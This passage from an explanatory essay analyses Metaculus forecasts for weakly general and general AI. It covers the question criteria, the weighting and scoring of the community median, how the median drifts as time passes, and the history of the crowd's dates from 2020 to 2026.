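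The number of steps matters because errors accumulate. Suppose a kit takes 500 operations and the robot can't repair a mistake. If it performs each operation correctly 99% of the time, it will finish fewer than 1% of its kits. At 99.9%, it will finish about 61%. A robot that notices and undoes its mistakes can make many more of them and still finish, so improving recovery may help more on this test than improving precision.

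The wording makes the task easier to pass, because Metaculus asks for only one demonstration and sets no time limit or minimum success rate. A lab whose robot succeeded in only 5% of attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, and it could publish a video of that one. The lab may choose the hardware, and no rule stops it from practising on the same kit. However, the condition also requires "general robotic capabilities", so a strict reader could reject a robot that had rehearsed one model car and could do little else.

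People could also reasonably disagree about whether a robot meets the requirement of a unified system, because many robots combine a large model that plans the work with a smaller program that moves the arms. The question's author and two AI experts may have to decide, and on this question they can do so without waiting for a full demonstration or a developer's claim.

### Why the date for general AI is later

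On 26 October 2026, the two Metaculus medians were about three years and two months apart. The lower quartiles were 18 months apart, and the upper quartiles almost seven years. A plausible explanation is that the extra conditions add little time if AI advances quickly, because the same advances would help robots, but a lot of time if AI advances slowly.

The longer Turing test and the robot test presumably account for most of the gap. But the question on general AI also leaves out some conditions of the easier question, including Montezuma's Revenge and the limit on SAT papers in the training data. A system could therefore count as the first general AI without counting as weakly general AI. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, but the gap reflects the conditions that Metaculus removed as well as those it added.

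An invented forecaster, Clara, can help show how much of the delay might come from the robot. She agrees with the crowd that general AI has a 25% chance of arriving by 26 March 2028 and a 50% chance by 8 November 2030. S is the date when a system can first pass the three software tests, and R is the date when it can build the car. If S and R are independent, her chance that all four tests can be passed by a given date is her chance that S falls by that date multiplied by her chance that R does.

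Suppose Clara considers the software tests and the robot test equally hard, so that these two chances are always the same. Each is then the square root of the total. For March 2028 that is √0.25, or 50%. Her median without the robot test is therefore March 2028, about two years and seven months earlier than with it.

Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Clara's view of the robot test | Chance of building the car by March 2028 / November 2030 | Chance of passing the software tests by March 2028 / November 2030 | Median without the robot test |
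|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than the software tests | 40% / 65% | 63% / 77% | Before March 2028 |
| Equally hard | 50% / 71% | 50% / 71% | March 2028 |
| Easier | 60% / 80% | 42% / 63% | About April 2029 |
| Certain to be passed first | At least 25% / 50% | 25% / 50% | November 2030 |

The first three rows assume independence, and the April 2029 date assumes that her probability rises steadily between the two dates. In the last row, the robot test never causes a delay, so dropping it has no effect.

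Assuming independence probably overstates the saving. An AI that could pass a two-hour test with a hostile judge would also be good at reading instructions and might speed up robotics research, so S and R should tend to come early or late together. The more closely they are linked, the less time is saved by dropping one. A saving of one or two years seems a fair guess, but it can't be confirmed from the crowd's published dates, which don't show which test the forecasters expect to come last.

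### Too strict and too weak

Critics can call this definition too strict or too lenient. It seems too strict because a system could transform office work and scientific research without being able to pick up a screw. Some forecasters now track milestones that involve only digital work. In November 2026, Zvi saw a substantial chance that AI would fully automate AI research or even do every digital task in 2027, although he put full automation of AI research that year at under 50%. Even if either happened, the Metaculus question could stay open until a robot could assemble a model Ferrari.

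Forecasts on another Metaculus question suggest the same problem. The question asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median of its 357 forecasters was 28.1 months in the October reading. Adding this to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This is only a rough check, because it adds medians from different groups and the range on the 28.1 months is very wide. Still, it would be odd for superintelligence to arrive before general intelligence. The most likely explanation is that the robot and the Turing test can delay "general AI" for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

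A supporter of the robot test could reply that much human work is physical, and that without the test, a machine could count as "general" even if it couldn't cook, nurse or repair a roof. This is a good argument for including some physical work, but a weaker one for making the date depend on assembling one model car, since a robot might be useful in thousands of kitchens and still lack the fine control to handle tiny parts.

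The opposite complaint, that a rigid system could pass every test, is the subject of the small Manifold market on whether the definition is too weak. Its creator suggests a rough standard for real generality, which is that the system should have no fundamental limitation that prevents it from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war, even if it lacks the resources to do so. The Metaculus tests fall far short of checking this, because MMLU questions and APPS problems are short and even the conversation ends after two hours. A system could do well on all of them and still lose track of a six-week project or fail to learn from its mistakes on the job.

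A good judge could expose part of this weakness. During a two-hour conversation, the judge might invent a card game, teach it to both participants, change a rule halfway through and see which of them adapts. A system that can't learn anything new would struggle with this, but it would have a much easier time with judges who stick to small talk and trivia. The breadth of ability that the question measures therefore depends heavily on which judges Metaculus' administrators accept.

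## How the crowd's date is calculated and why it moves when nothing happens

The crowd's median for weakly general AI combines many forecasts, some of them years old. The newest get most of the weight, so the date can move because somebody joins, leaves or comes back. It should also move as time passes without such an AI appearing. Both can happen without anyone changing their mind about how fast AI is progressing.

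### From one forecast to the crowd's date

A forecaster on Metaculus enters a probability curve rather than a single date. One slider sets the most likely date, and others set how wide and how lopsided the curve is. A forecast can combine up to five curves with different weights. Someone who expects AI either soon or much later could put 70% of the weight on a narrow peak around 2028 and 30% on a broad hump around 2060. Forecasters can also place probability outside the question's range, which for weakly general AI runs from March 2020 to January 2200.

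To calculate the community prediction, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and, by default, leaves out bots. It numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast number n the weight

w(n) ∝ e^√n

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and e is about 2.718. On a yes/no question, the community prediction is the weighted median of the probabilities. On a date question, where each forecast is a whole curve, Metaculus takes the weighted average of the curves and reads the median off the result.

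Suppose only Dan, Elif, Farid and Greta have made forecasts, in that order. The right-hand columns show each person's estimate of the chance that the AI arrives by the end of the given year.

| Forecaster | Weight | Share of weight | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan (oldest) | 2.72 | 13.7% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Elif | 4.11 | 20.7% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Farid | 5.65 | 28.4% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
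| Greta (newest) | 7.39 | 37.2% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Crowd | 19.87 | 100% | 30% | 47% | 59% | 73% |

The crowd's figure for 2030 is the sum of the individual figures, each multiplied by that person's share of the weight:

0.137 × 10% + 0.207 × 25% + 0.284 × 50% + 0.372 × 70% ≈ 47%

The crowd's probability passes 50% between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032. If it rises steadily between those dates, the median is July 2031. With equal weights, the median would be October 2032. The weighting makes the date 15 months earlier here because the people who expect AI soon happened to forecast last.

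Greta's forecast counts 2.7 times as much as Dan's, and the differences are much larger in a large crowd. If 1,800 forecasts are standing, the newest has about 1.2% of the weight, the newest 57 have half of it, and the newest 200 have about 92%. The oldest 900 together have less than a thousandth of 1%. The date therefore depends mostly on far fewer forecasters than the number shown on the page. As a rule of thumb, Metaculus expects a substantial change once about √N people have forecast or updated on a question with N forecasters, which is about 42 people for 1,800 forecasters.

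### Old forecasts and changing membership

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts and not on their age in days. If nobody touched the question for a year, the newest forecast would be a year old and would still count the most. And if someone with an old forecast submits it again unchanged, which Metaculus calls reaffirming, it becomes the newest. In the example with four forecasters, this makes a large difference:

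| What Dan does | Crowd's median |
|---|---|
| Nothing | July 2031 |
| Reaffirms his forecast | March 2033 |
| Withdraws his forecast | August 2030 |

The earliest and latest of these dates are two years and seven months apart, even though none of the four people changes their mind. One person has much less influence in a crowd of 1,800, but a few dozen people returning in the same month could have a similar effect.

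Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* says that some forecasts "grow stale". The site now withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. This works well for a question that lasts a year, but the question on weakly general AI opened in January 2020 and will close in January 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years. Under the default setting, a forecast from the opening day would stand until 2038. Users can choose a shorter period, but automatic withdrawal has probably made no difference yet to most forecasts on this question. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts much more weight, which does far more to limit the influence of old ones.

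A crowd with many old forecasts can also be slow to react to news. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* discusses an example in which many people give an 80% chance that a country will be occupied in a war, and events then make 10% more realistic. If only a couple of people a day enter 10%, the average falls gradually, and an onlooker might think new evidence was coming in every day. The steep weights shorten this delay but don't remove it.

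According to the same post, a gradual drift can be reasonable. When a sports team has a large lead but could still lose, its odds of winning improve as the match goes on, even if nobody scores. A forecast of a date should drift for a similar reason.

Two copies of the question from summer 2025 show how hard small movements are to interpret. On 18 July, the question had 1,663 forecasters and a median of 2 May 2027. By 31 August, it had 11 more forecasters and the median had moved earlier, to 19 April 2027, but both quartiles had moved later and the share of probability beyond 2200 had risen from 1.5% to 2.3%. A single newcomer could have caused that rise. If all 1,674 forecasts were still active, the newest had about 1.25% of the weight, so one person who put two-thirds of their probability beyond 2200 would have raised the crowd's share by 0.8 percentage points.

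In an exploratory analysis for the Metaculus Journal, a Metaculus employee measured how much individual users influenced the community prediction on yes/no questions. For each user on each question, he recalculated the prediction as if that person had never taken part and compared the two Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. In more than 90% of cases, leaving one person out changed the score by no more than 2%. But even on questions with over 100 forecasters, leaving out some individuals changed it by 5% to 10%.

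Some people had a large effect just by entering the crowd's current figure, probably because these copies make the median respond more slowly to later forecasts. The analysis measured accuracy on yes/no questions, so it is only a rough guide to how far one person can move a date.

### What the scores reward

Metaculus scores a date forecast by the height of the forecaster's curve at the date when the event happened. If f is that height, on a scale where a completely flat curve has a height of 1, the score is roughly

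50 × ln(f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A flat curve scores zero, and doubling the height at the right date adds about 35 points. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the best possible score at any moment is +183 and the worst is −230. The site calls this the Baseline score. It also gives a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question.

Both scores are designed to be "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by entering exactly what they believe. A curve with a tall, narrow peak scores well if the peak is in the right place, but a forecaster who isn't that confident can expect a lower score from it than from a curve that matches their beliefs.

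However, the scores give forecasters little reason to keep their entries up to date on a question this long. Metaculus averages each score over the question's whole scheduled life, and if the event comes early, every remaining year counts as zero. If weakly general AI arrives in January 2028, the question will have been live for 8 of its 180 years. A forecaster who had a score of +100 for all eight years would receive

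100 × 8/180 ≈ 4.4 points

Someone who improved their curve by 35 points in January 2027 would gain only about 0.2 points. The same improvement at the start of a one-year question that ran the full year would earn all 35 points. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* also lists the desire to be right, to learn about the world and to have fun as motives, and these probably matter more on a question about AI.

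The scoring is also less reliable at rewarding honest forecasts from people who never come back. By default, a forecast left alone keeps collecting points until AI arrives or the 18 years run out, so it can collect them for longer if AI arrives late. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in January 2030 or January 2042. Her forecast would count for 4 years in the first case and 16 in the second. If she never intends to update it, she maximises her expected total by assigning probabilities in that proportion, 20% to 2030 and 80% to 2042. If she will return after 2030 and correct her forecast, an honest 50% for each is best. Few people are likely to do this calculation, but the scoring can't be relied on to encourage honest forecasts from people who won't update them.

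### When time passes without the event

Let T be the arrival date and F(t) the chance that a forecast gives to arrival by date t. Suppose date s comes and the event has not happened. The forecast had put F(s) on dates up to s, and this probability is now lost. What remains is 1 − F(s), of which F(t) − F(s) lies between s and t. The new chance of arrival by t is therefore

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

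where the vertical bar means "given that". The new median is the date at which this chance equals one half, which is the date where

F(t) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

In the copy of 31 August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If 9 January 2026 passes without the event, F(s) is 0.25, so the new median is the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%. That percentage is halfway between the old median and the old upper quartile, and the midpoint between their dates is in November 2028.

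If the monthly chance of arrival, given that AI hasn't yet arrived, were constant between those two dates, the new median would be August 2028. The actual median is probably somewhat earlier, because forecasters tend to put more probability on the near future than on the years after it. Time alone would have pushed the crowd's date back by 15 to 19 months.

A later median does not by itself show that forecasters have become more sceptical. In February and March 2026, Metaculus showed medians of February and April 2028 respectively, 10 and 12 months later than the median the previous August. The median could have moved even further if forecasters had learned only that AI had not arrived by January.

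The calculation makes some strong assumptions, including that everyone agrees the event hasn't happened. Some forecasters may think that an existing system already qualifies. If that belief accounted for 15 of the 25 percentage points before 9 January, only the other 10 would be lost, and the new median would be December 2027. The readings from February and March fall between this date and the results of the full calculation, so we can't conclude from them that forecasters had become more optimistic.

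The calculation also combines the crowd's forecasts as if they came from one person. For example, two forecasters, Hugo and Ines, have equal weight. Hugo gives a 50% chance to arrival in 2026 and 25% each to 2027 and 2028. Ines spreads her probability evenly over the ten years from 2029 to 2038. Their combined forecast has a median at the end of 2028.

If 2026 passes without the event, Hugo should give 50% each to 2027 and 2028, while Ines has nothing to change. Their joint median is still the end of 2028, although both have updated correctly. Applied to their combined curve, the formula would give the middle of 2031, because Hugo put so much probability on 2026 that the formula cuts his share of the total from a half to a third. Metaculus' weights don't make this adjustment, since they depend only on who forecast most recently. The crowd's median can therefore move less than the formula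 implies, or not at all.

The calculation also assumes that the same forecasters remain and that no other news arrives. Neither was likely in early 2026, when AI companies were releasing new models all the time.

A reader can still use the formula on a published forecast. On 26 October 2026, the crowd's median was 3 September 2027, and at least a quarter of its probability was on dates that had already passed. For someone who is sure that no existing system qualifies but otherwise accepts the crowd's curve, removing that quarter gives a median of about October 2028 by linear interpolation, 13 months later than the published one.

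### The chance of arrival by a fixed date

A better way to detect changes of opinion is to pick a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, and track the crowd's probability of arrival by then. The chart on Metaculus can switch to a cumulative curve that shows this probability for any date in the range.

One advantage is that a percentage point is always the same amount of probability, whereas how far a median moves depends on how thinly the probability is spread around it. In the August 2025 copy, each percentage point covered an average of 19 days between the lower quartile and the median, but 46 days between the median and the upper quartile. A small change of opinion can therefore look more than twice as large if it moves the median later rather than earlier.

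Anyone who has the individual forecasts can also calculate how much each person contributed to the crowd's fixed-date chance, because it is the weighted average of the individual chances, as in the example with Dan and his three colleagues. This isn't possible with medians, because the crowd's median is not an average of the individual medians.

Time still affects the fixed-date chance, but the size of the effect is easier to work out. The August crowd gave a 75% chance of arrival by 5 June 2030. If the event happened by 9 January 2026, which had a 25% chance, this figure would rise to 100%. Otherwise it would fall to

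(0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 67%

The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 75% again. A consistent forecaster should therefore not expect the figure to rise or fall on average. If the event doesn't happen, the figure should drop by eight points, and any other change must have another cause. This calculation uses only the quartiles that Metaculus published, so it needs no interpolation.

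The two measures can even imply opposite changes in the crowd's view. Between 31 August 2025 and 26 October 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved four and a half months later, from 19 April to 3 September 2027, which on its own suggests slightly more scepticism. Over the same period, the upper quartile moved earlier, from 5 June 2030 to 1 November 2029. The crowd's estimate of the chance of arrival by 5 June 2030 must therefore have risen above 75%, although time passing without an arrival should have lowered it.

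For a fair comparison, both forecasts need the same correction for time. By linear interpolation, the August 2025 crowd gave a 41% chance of arrival by 26 October 2026. Without the event, its chance for June 2030 should have fallen to

(0.75 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 58%

The October 2026 crowd still had about 27% of its probability on dates that had passed. Removing this leaves a chance of at least

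(0.75 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 66%

The crowd had therefore become at least eight percentage points more confident of arrival by June 2030, even though its median date was later. The interpolated figures are rough, but the rise is fairly certain. It would disappear only if the August 2025 crowd had put almost no probability on January to October 2026, which is implausible for a period so close to its median.

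The crowd's estimated chance of AI by a fixed date rose, perhaps because new models impressed long-standing forecasters, or because newcomers who had expected AI soon all along came to dominate the crowd. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing forecasts from the same people at both times.

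## How the two crowd dates moved from 2020 to 2026

Nearly all of the fall in the Metaculus dates happened in about a year. In spring 2022, the crowd's median dates were October 2042 for weakly general AI and mid-2057 for general AI. A year later, they were January 2026 and October 2031. Both have since moved back and forth by a year or two. By 26 October 2026, the date for weakly general AI was 20 months later than in spring 2023, and the date for general AI was only 11 months earlier.

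### The readings

The figures for the early years come mostly from people who recorded them at the time. The Decoder's news report *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published soon after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, gives the medians for that spring, a year earlier and early 2020. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported a sudden drop on 12 April 2022, and readers added older values in the comments.

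Most figures from late 2024 onward come from archived copies of Metaculus pages, some of which are older than their archive dates. The number of forecasters rises over time, so it is a more reliable guide to the order of the copies than those dates. The "late 2024" and "early 2025" labels in the table are estimates based on that number. Some rows combine readings from different days in the same period.

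| Date of reading | Forecasters (weakly general / general) | Weakly general AI: median (quartiles) | First general AI: median (quartiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 20 / – | About 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | – | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | – | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | – | Oct 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 354 / – | 2036 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | – | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | 747 / – | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 |
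| Late 2024 | 1,516 / – | Nov 2027 (Dec 2025 – Jun 2032) | – |
| Late 2024 | 1,523 / – | Oct 2027 (Dec 2025 – Mar 2032) | Jul 2032 |
| Late 2024 | – / 1,421 | – | Nov 2031 (Jun 2027 – Apr 2042) |
| About December 2024 | 1,554 / 1,437 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | Jan 2032 (Jul 2027 – Apr 2043) |
| Early 2025 | 1,581 / 1,499 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 |
| July 2025 | 1,663 / – | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | – |
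| August 2025 | 1,674 / 1,741 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – Jun 2030) | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) |
| About September 2025 | – | May 2027 (Jan 2026 – Jul 2030) | Oct 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | – | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) |
| About November 2025 | – | Nov 2027 | Aug 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | Feb 2028 | Apr 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | Apr 2028 | Sep 2032 |
| July 2026 | – | Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 |
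| 26 October 2026 | About 1,800 / 1,900 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

Leong's post calls its subject "the first AGI", so readers could easily match it to the wrong question. The post reports a six-year fall to 2036, so the median had been 2042. This matches The Decoder's figure for weakly general AI and is 15 years too early for general AI. The table therefore lists the post and its comments as evidence about the easier question, which originally had AGI in its title. Other posts and news stories from before 2023 about "the Metaculus AGI date" need the same check.

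### Before ChatGPT

The forecast for weakly general AI was unstable at first. It started at about 2050, with only about 20 participants. The background text in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) quotes expert surveys with dates from 2040 to well past 2100, and a newcomer might well pick 2050 after reading it. The median was 2032 by August 2020, but had risen back to 2047 by October 2021.

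OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, which could explain the early fall. But in a crowd of 20, the newest five forecasts have more than half the weight under Metaculus' current formula, so a few new forecasters could also explain it. The rise in 2021 is harder to explain. A year passing without such an AI rules out only a little of the probability in a forecast centred on 2032, so time alone couldn't have added 15 years. Greg Colbourn, who pointed out both changes in the comments on Leong's post, wondered whether forecasters were reacting to the lack of a GPT-4 announcement.

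Leong expected that "recent papers" had caused the April 2022 drop and linked to four of them. Colbourn suggested that forecasters saw PaLM, a large language model that Google had just announced, as equivalent to GPT-4. Both were guessing at other people's reasons, and neither said that a particular result had changed his own forecast.

Other readers suspected that the crowd's membership had changed. One noted that about 60 people had joined in a few days and thought alarm on LessWrong and attention from a popular blog might have brought them in. Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had moved their dates or newcomers had added earlier ones, and found that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

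Under the current weights, if the 70 newcomers had made the 70 newest forecasts, they would have had about 87% of the weight and almost entirely determined the median. They would have had much less weight if many existing forecasters updated in the same weeks. The median doesn't show which happened, so the drop is only weak evidence that the papers persuaded anyone who had previously expected a late date.

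The medians kept falling through the summer. On 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the weakly general AI median fell by 17 years and the general AI median by 26. About 14 and 17 of those years, respectively, had already been lost by the end of October, so ChatGPT came too late to have caused most of the change.

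### GPT-4 and a failed extrapolation

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported new forecasts of a little over two years for weakly general AI and about ten for general AI. A journalist at The Decoder wrote that recent advances, especially in language models, were "probably" the reason. This is plausible, but it is an inference.

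An anonymous commenter on Leong's post came closer to giving a first-person reason. The commenter wrote that people who had used GPT-3 early might have seen all this coming, but "for most of us, it was the public release" that counted. Before that, the commenter said, AI news had sounded as breathless as a cryptocurrency scam, and only direct use could distinguish GPT-4 from an overpromoted system such as IBM's Watson. This would explain why forecasts could move long after the underlying research was public, but not the larger fall before ChatGPT, unless most of the people behind that fall had earlier access.

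GPT-4 had not met the Metaculus criteria for weak AGI, which included exploring the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, but some readers thought it had already settled the question. In a discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) on another forum, Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

One of Leong's readers, Gabe M, plotted the predicted year of general AI against the date of each prediction and fitted a straight line. The predicted year had fallen by 5.5 years for every year that passed. If that trend continued, the predicted date would meet the present on 9 October 2025. When he used only the predictions from 2022 onwards, the predicted year fell by 16 years per year, and the two dates would meet on 31 October 2023.

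The first line was already wrong when he drew it, because a straight line can't describe a series that rises and then falls. Extended back from October 2025 at 5.5 years per year, it gives a median of about 2040 for March 2023, but the actual median was about 2033. The commenter Gwern pointed out that the plot looked like an upside-down V, with dates drifting later throughout 2021 and then dropping "like a stone".

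The timing of the peak also doesn't fit the usual explanations well. Gwern placed it around December 2021, before PaLM, the image generator DALL-E 2 or Gato, a DeepMind system that could play Atari games, chat and control a robot arm. He remembered 2021 as a year of strong results, which makes the drift toward later dates odd. Another commenter, dsj, replied that the series was too noisy to date the turn to a particular month. He saw one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat stretch, and suggested that the new technique of asking models to reason step by step might have contributed.

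The later readings support dsj's description better than either line. By late 2024, the median for weakly general AI had moved from January 2026 to November 2027, which was still about three years away. The median for general AI stayed around 2031 and 2032. Over the same period, the crowd forecasting weakly general AI roughly doubled, from 747 to 1,516.

### From the reasoning models to autumn 2025

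In late 2024, OpenAI introduced o1 and then o3, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Around the same time, Metaculus' median date for weakly general AI moved ten months earlier, from 21 October 2027 to 11 December 2026. Only 31 people joined between the two copies of the question page that show these dates. Even if all of them made the newest forecasts, they would have had only about a third of the weight in the median, so this move depended less on newcomers than the 2022 move may have.

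The probability rose modestly between the two copies. The first gave a 50% chance of weakly general AI by 21 October 2027, and linear interpolation from the second gives about 58% for the same date.

The date for general AI reached its low a little later, at April 2030 in early 2025. A LessWrong comparison summarised by Longterm Wiki gives a similar median of mid-2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2039. Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines* links the growing belief in short timelines to the reasoning models o1 and o3. The entry is machine-written, and its automated check rates it only partly supported, but the source it cites does say that this belief spread widely in the AI world after the models appeared. The models are therefore a better-documented cause than most, though the evidence is about people in AI generally and doesn't show why Metaculus forecasters changed their dates.

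Most of the shift had reversed by August 2025, when the median dates were April 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for general AI. The date for general AI was later than it had been the previous December. Metaculus' figure for general AI is from 9 August, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing.

By about September, the date for general AI had moved 15 months later, from July 2032 to October 2033, while Metaculus showed only a three-week change for weakly general AI. On a rough estimate, two months passing without general AI arriving should have moved its date about four months later. That leaves about 11 months to be explained by something else, such as changed opinions or a different mix of active forecasters.

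In October, the date for weakly general AI caught up, moving from 9 May to 17 October 2027. A larger share of its probability lay in the near future, so the passing of time alone could account for most or all of the move. Metaculus displayed recent headlines next to the question, including "OpenAI has an AGI problem" and "The economy doesn't need true AGI". They fit a cooler mood about AGI, but the site picks them by topic, and they don't show what forecasters were thinking.

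Metaculus also lets users vote on "key factors", events that would make the date earlier or later. Many of the votes are hard to take seriously as reasons for the forecasts. In the same October copy, the top factor for weakly general AI was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. An AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna was second, with 22. Reliable AI agents that can complete more than 50 steps had one vote.

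The direction labels are also confusing. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page on general AI labels a war over Taiwan, strong American regulation and a collapse in AI funding "Earlier", and reliable agents "later". Read literally, this would mean the crowd expects a collapse in AI funding to speed up AI, so the labels are probably the wrong way round.

### Opposite movements in 2026

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the date for weakly general AI moved nine months later, from November 2027 to August 2028, while the date for general AI moved ten months earlier, from August 2033 to October 2032. Passing time pushes both dates later, especially the nearer one, so the crowd could have become more optimistic about both milestones even though only the date for general AI moved earlier.

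Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, improved quickly in early 2026. This may have brought the general AI date forward, but the only evidence is that the two happened at about the same time. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the page as it was on 15 March, 17 days after the previous copy. Between the two copies, the median moved forward by seven months, from April 2033 to September 2032, while the number of comments stayed at 650. Votes for reliable agents rose from eight to ten, but votes for a loss of funding also rose by two.

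Between July and 26 October 2026, the date for weakly general AI then moved almost a year earlier, and the date for general AI moved 23 months earlier. The passage of time alone can't explain a move to earlier dates. The forecast chance of general AI by October 2032 rose from 50% to about 58%, close to the increase for weakly general AI when the reasoning models appeared.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September is an obvious possible cause of the change in the October reading, as is a broader sense that earlier forecasts had been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published on 24 October, Todd (2026) argued that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. He included himself, although critics of his March 2025 essay had accused him of believing company hype. The article probably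 had little effect on the October reading, which came only two days later, but other forecasters may have reached the same view independently.

The Metaculus forecast of the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence is some independent evidence that the crowd changed its opinion, because the gap doesn't automatically lengthen while forecasters wait for the first milestone. The median was 42.6 months in March 2023, 42.2 in late 2024, 32.8 in October 2025 and 28.1 in October 2026. But the quartiles of the latest forecast are about eight months and almost ten years, so the recent fall is small compared with the crowd's uncertainty.

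The October 2026 reading also predates the revised timelines that Zvi described in November, after a report by METR, which tests AI models.

### The claim that general AI was 50 years away

80,000 Hours wrote that the "mean estimate" on Metaculus had fallen from 50 years to five years over a four-year period. *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025), an abstract of the same article, gives a Metaculus forecast of a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031. It adds that the definition may confuse robotic abilities with cognitive ones. The claim must therefore concern the question on the first general AI, since the one on weakly general AI has no robot test.

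Five years is about right for the end of the period, because a median of April 2030 was about five years away in early 2025. But it can't be a mean. In December 2024, Metaculus showed quartiles about 2.6 and 18.3 years ahead, a median 7.0 years ahead and 2.7% of the probability after 2199, at least 175 years ahead. Leaving aside dates already past, the smallest possible mean comes from placing each share of the probability at the earliest date it could occupy:

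0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 2.6 + 0.25 × 7.0 + 0.223 × 18.3 + 0.027 × 175 ≈ 11 years

The mean was therefore at least 11 years away when the median was seven. The 2.7% beyond 2199 accounts for almost five of those years. The median fell by 21 months between that reading and early 2025, but that wouldn't have brought the mean down to five years unless the long tail had nearly vanished.

The starting figure of 50 years is more doubtful. In early 2021, four years before early 2025, a median 50 years away would have been 2071. Gabe M's straight line gives about 2052 for the start of 2021, or 31 years away. The actual median may have been earlier, since a straight line through values that rise and then fall tends to be too high at the ends. In spring 2022 the median was mid-2057, or 35 years away. It could have been later for a while around the peak in late 2021, but no median in the table is as much as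 50 years away.

80,000 Hours may have compared a mean at the start with a median at the end, or it may have used "mean" loosely for the crowd's forecast. Longterm Wiki repeats the claim as a fall in the median from 50 years to five "since 2020". A safer claim is that the median for general AI fell from about 35 years away in spring 2022 to about five in early 2025. Only about three years of that 30-year drop come from the passage of time.

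Forecasts on the easier question don't support the original claim either. The median date was about 30 years away in early 2020 and 26 years away in October 2021.

### Other crowds

Forecasts on Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general AI question seem to have moved much less than those on Metaculus itself. Manifold's expected year was 2036.04 in both April and December 2025 and 2036.38 in April 2026, a shift of about four months. Over roughly the same year, the Metaculus median moved from 2030 to 2033 and then back to 2032.

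The market had 23 traders in all three readings, and its average stayed the same to two decimal places for eight months. This is probably because there was little trading, rather than because traders were confident in the forecast. If so, the average is weak evidence of what people thought of GPT-5 or coding agents.

Manifold's figure is six years later than the Metaculus figure from early 2025, but this doesn't show that its traders expect slower progress, because Manifold's figure is a mean and the Metaculus figure is a median. The August 2025 Metaculus forecast would have a mean of about 2038 if the dates in each of the first three quarters of its distribution averaged the midpoint of that quarter's range and the dates in the last quarter averaged 2060. On that assumption, Manifold's traders expected general AI slightly sooner than the Metaculus crowd did.

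The real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket have offered contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a set date that it has achieved AGI. A contract's price is roughly the probability of an announcement by that date, not a mean or median forecast date. Announcing AGI is also a different event from passing the Metaculus tests, and either could happen without the other.

In about September 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI, and a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 26 January 2026. Some of that 25% probably covered dates that had already passed, and a lab might not describe a system that passed four modest tests as AGI. A low probability of such a claim is therefore compatible with an early date for weakly general AI.

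Even on Metaculus, a different milestone can change the date by a decade. In about November 2025, the Metaculus forecast was August 2033 for the first general AI and February 2044 for "transformative AI", which usually means AI with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution's. Only 164 people contributed to the second forecast, so differences in who forecast may explain part of the gap.

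## What surveys of AI experts say and how their wording moves the date

In October 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that can do all human work was 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on the wording of the question. All three dates come from one survey by AI Impacts, which has put nearly the same questions to published researchers four times since 2016. The survey's best-known figure is the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which was 2047 in that survey and 2042 in the latest one. The experts on the LEAP panel give a later date, 2050, for a milestone that is in most respects easier. Any estimate of how far experts disagree with the Metaculus crowd about AI progress therefore has to account for differences in wording.

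### Four surveys since 2016

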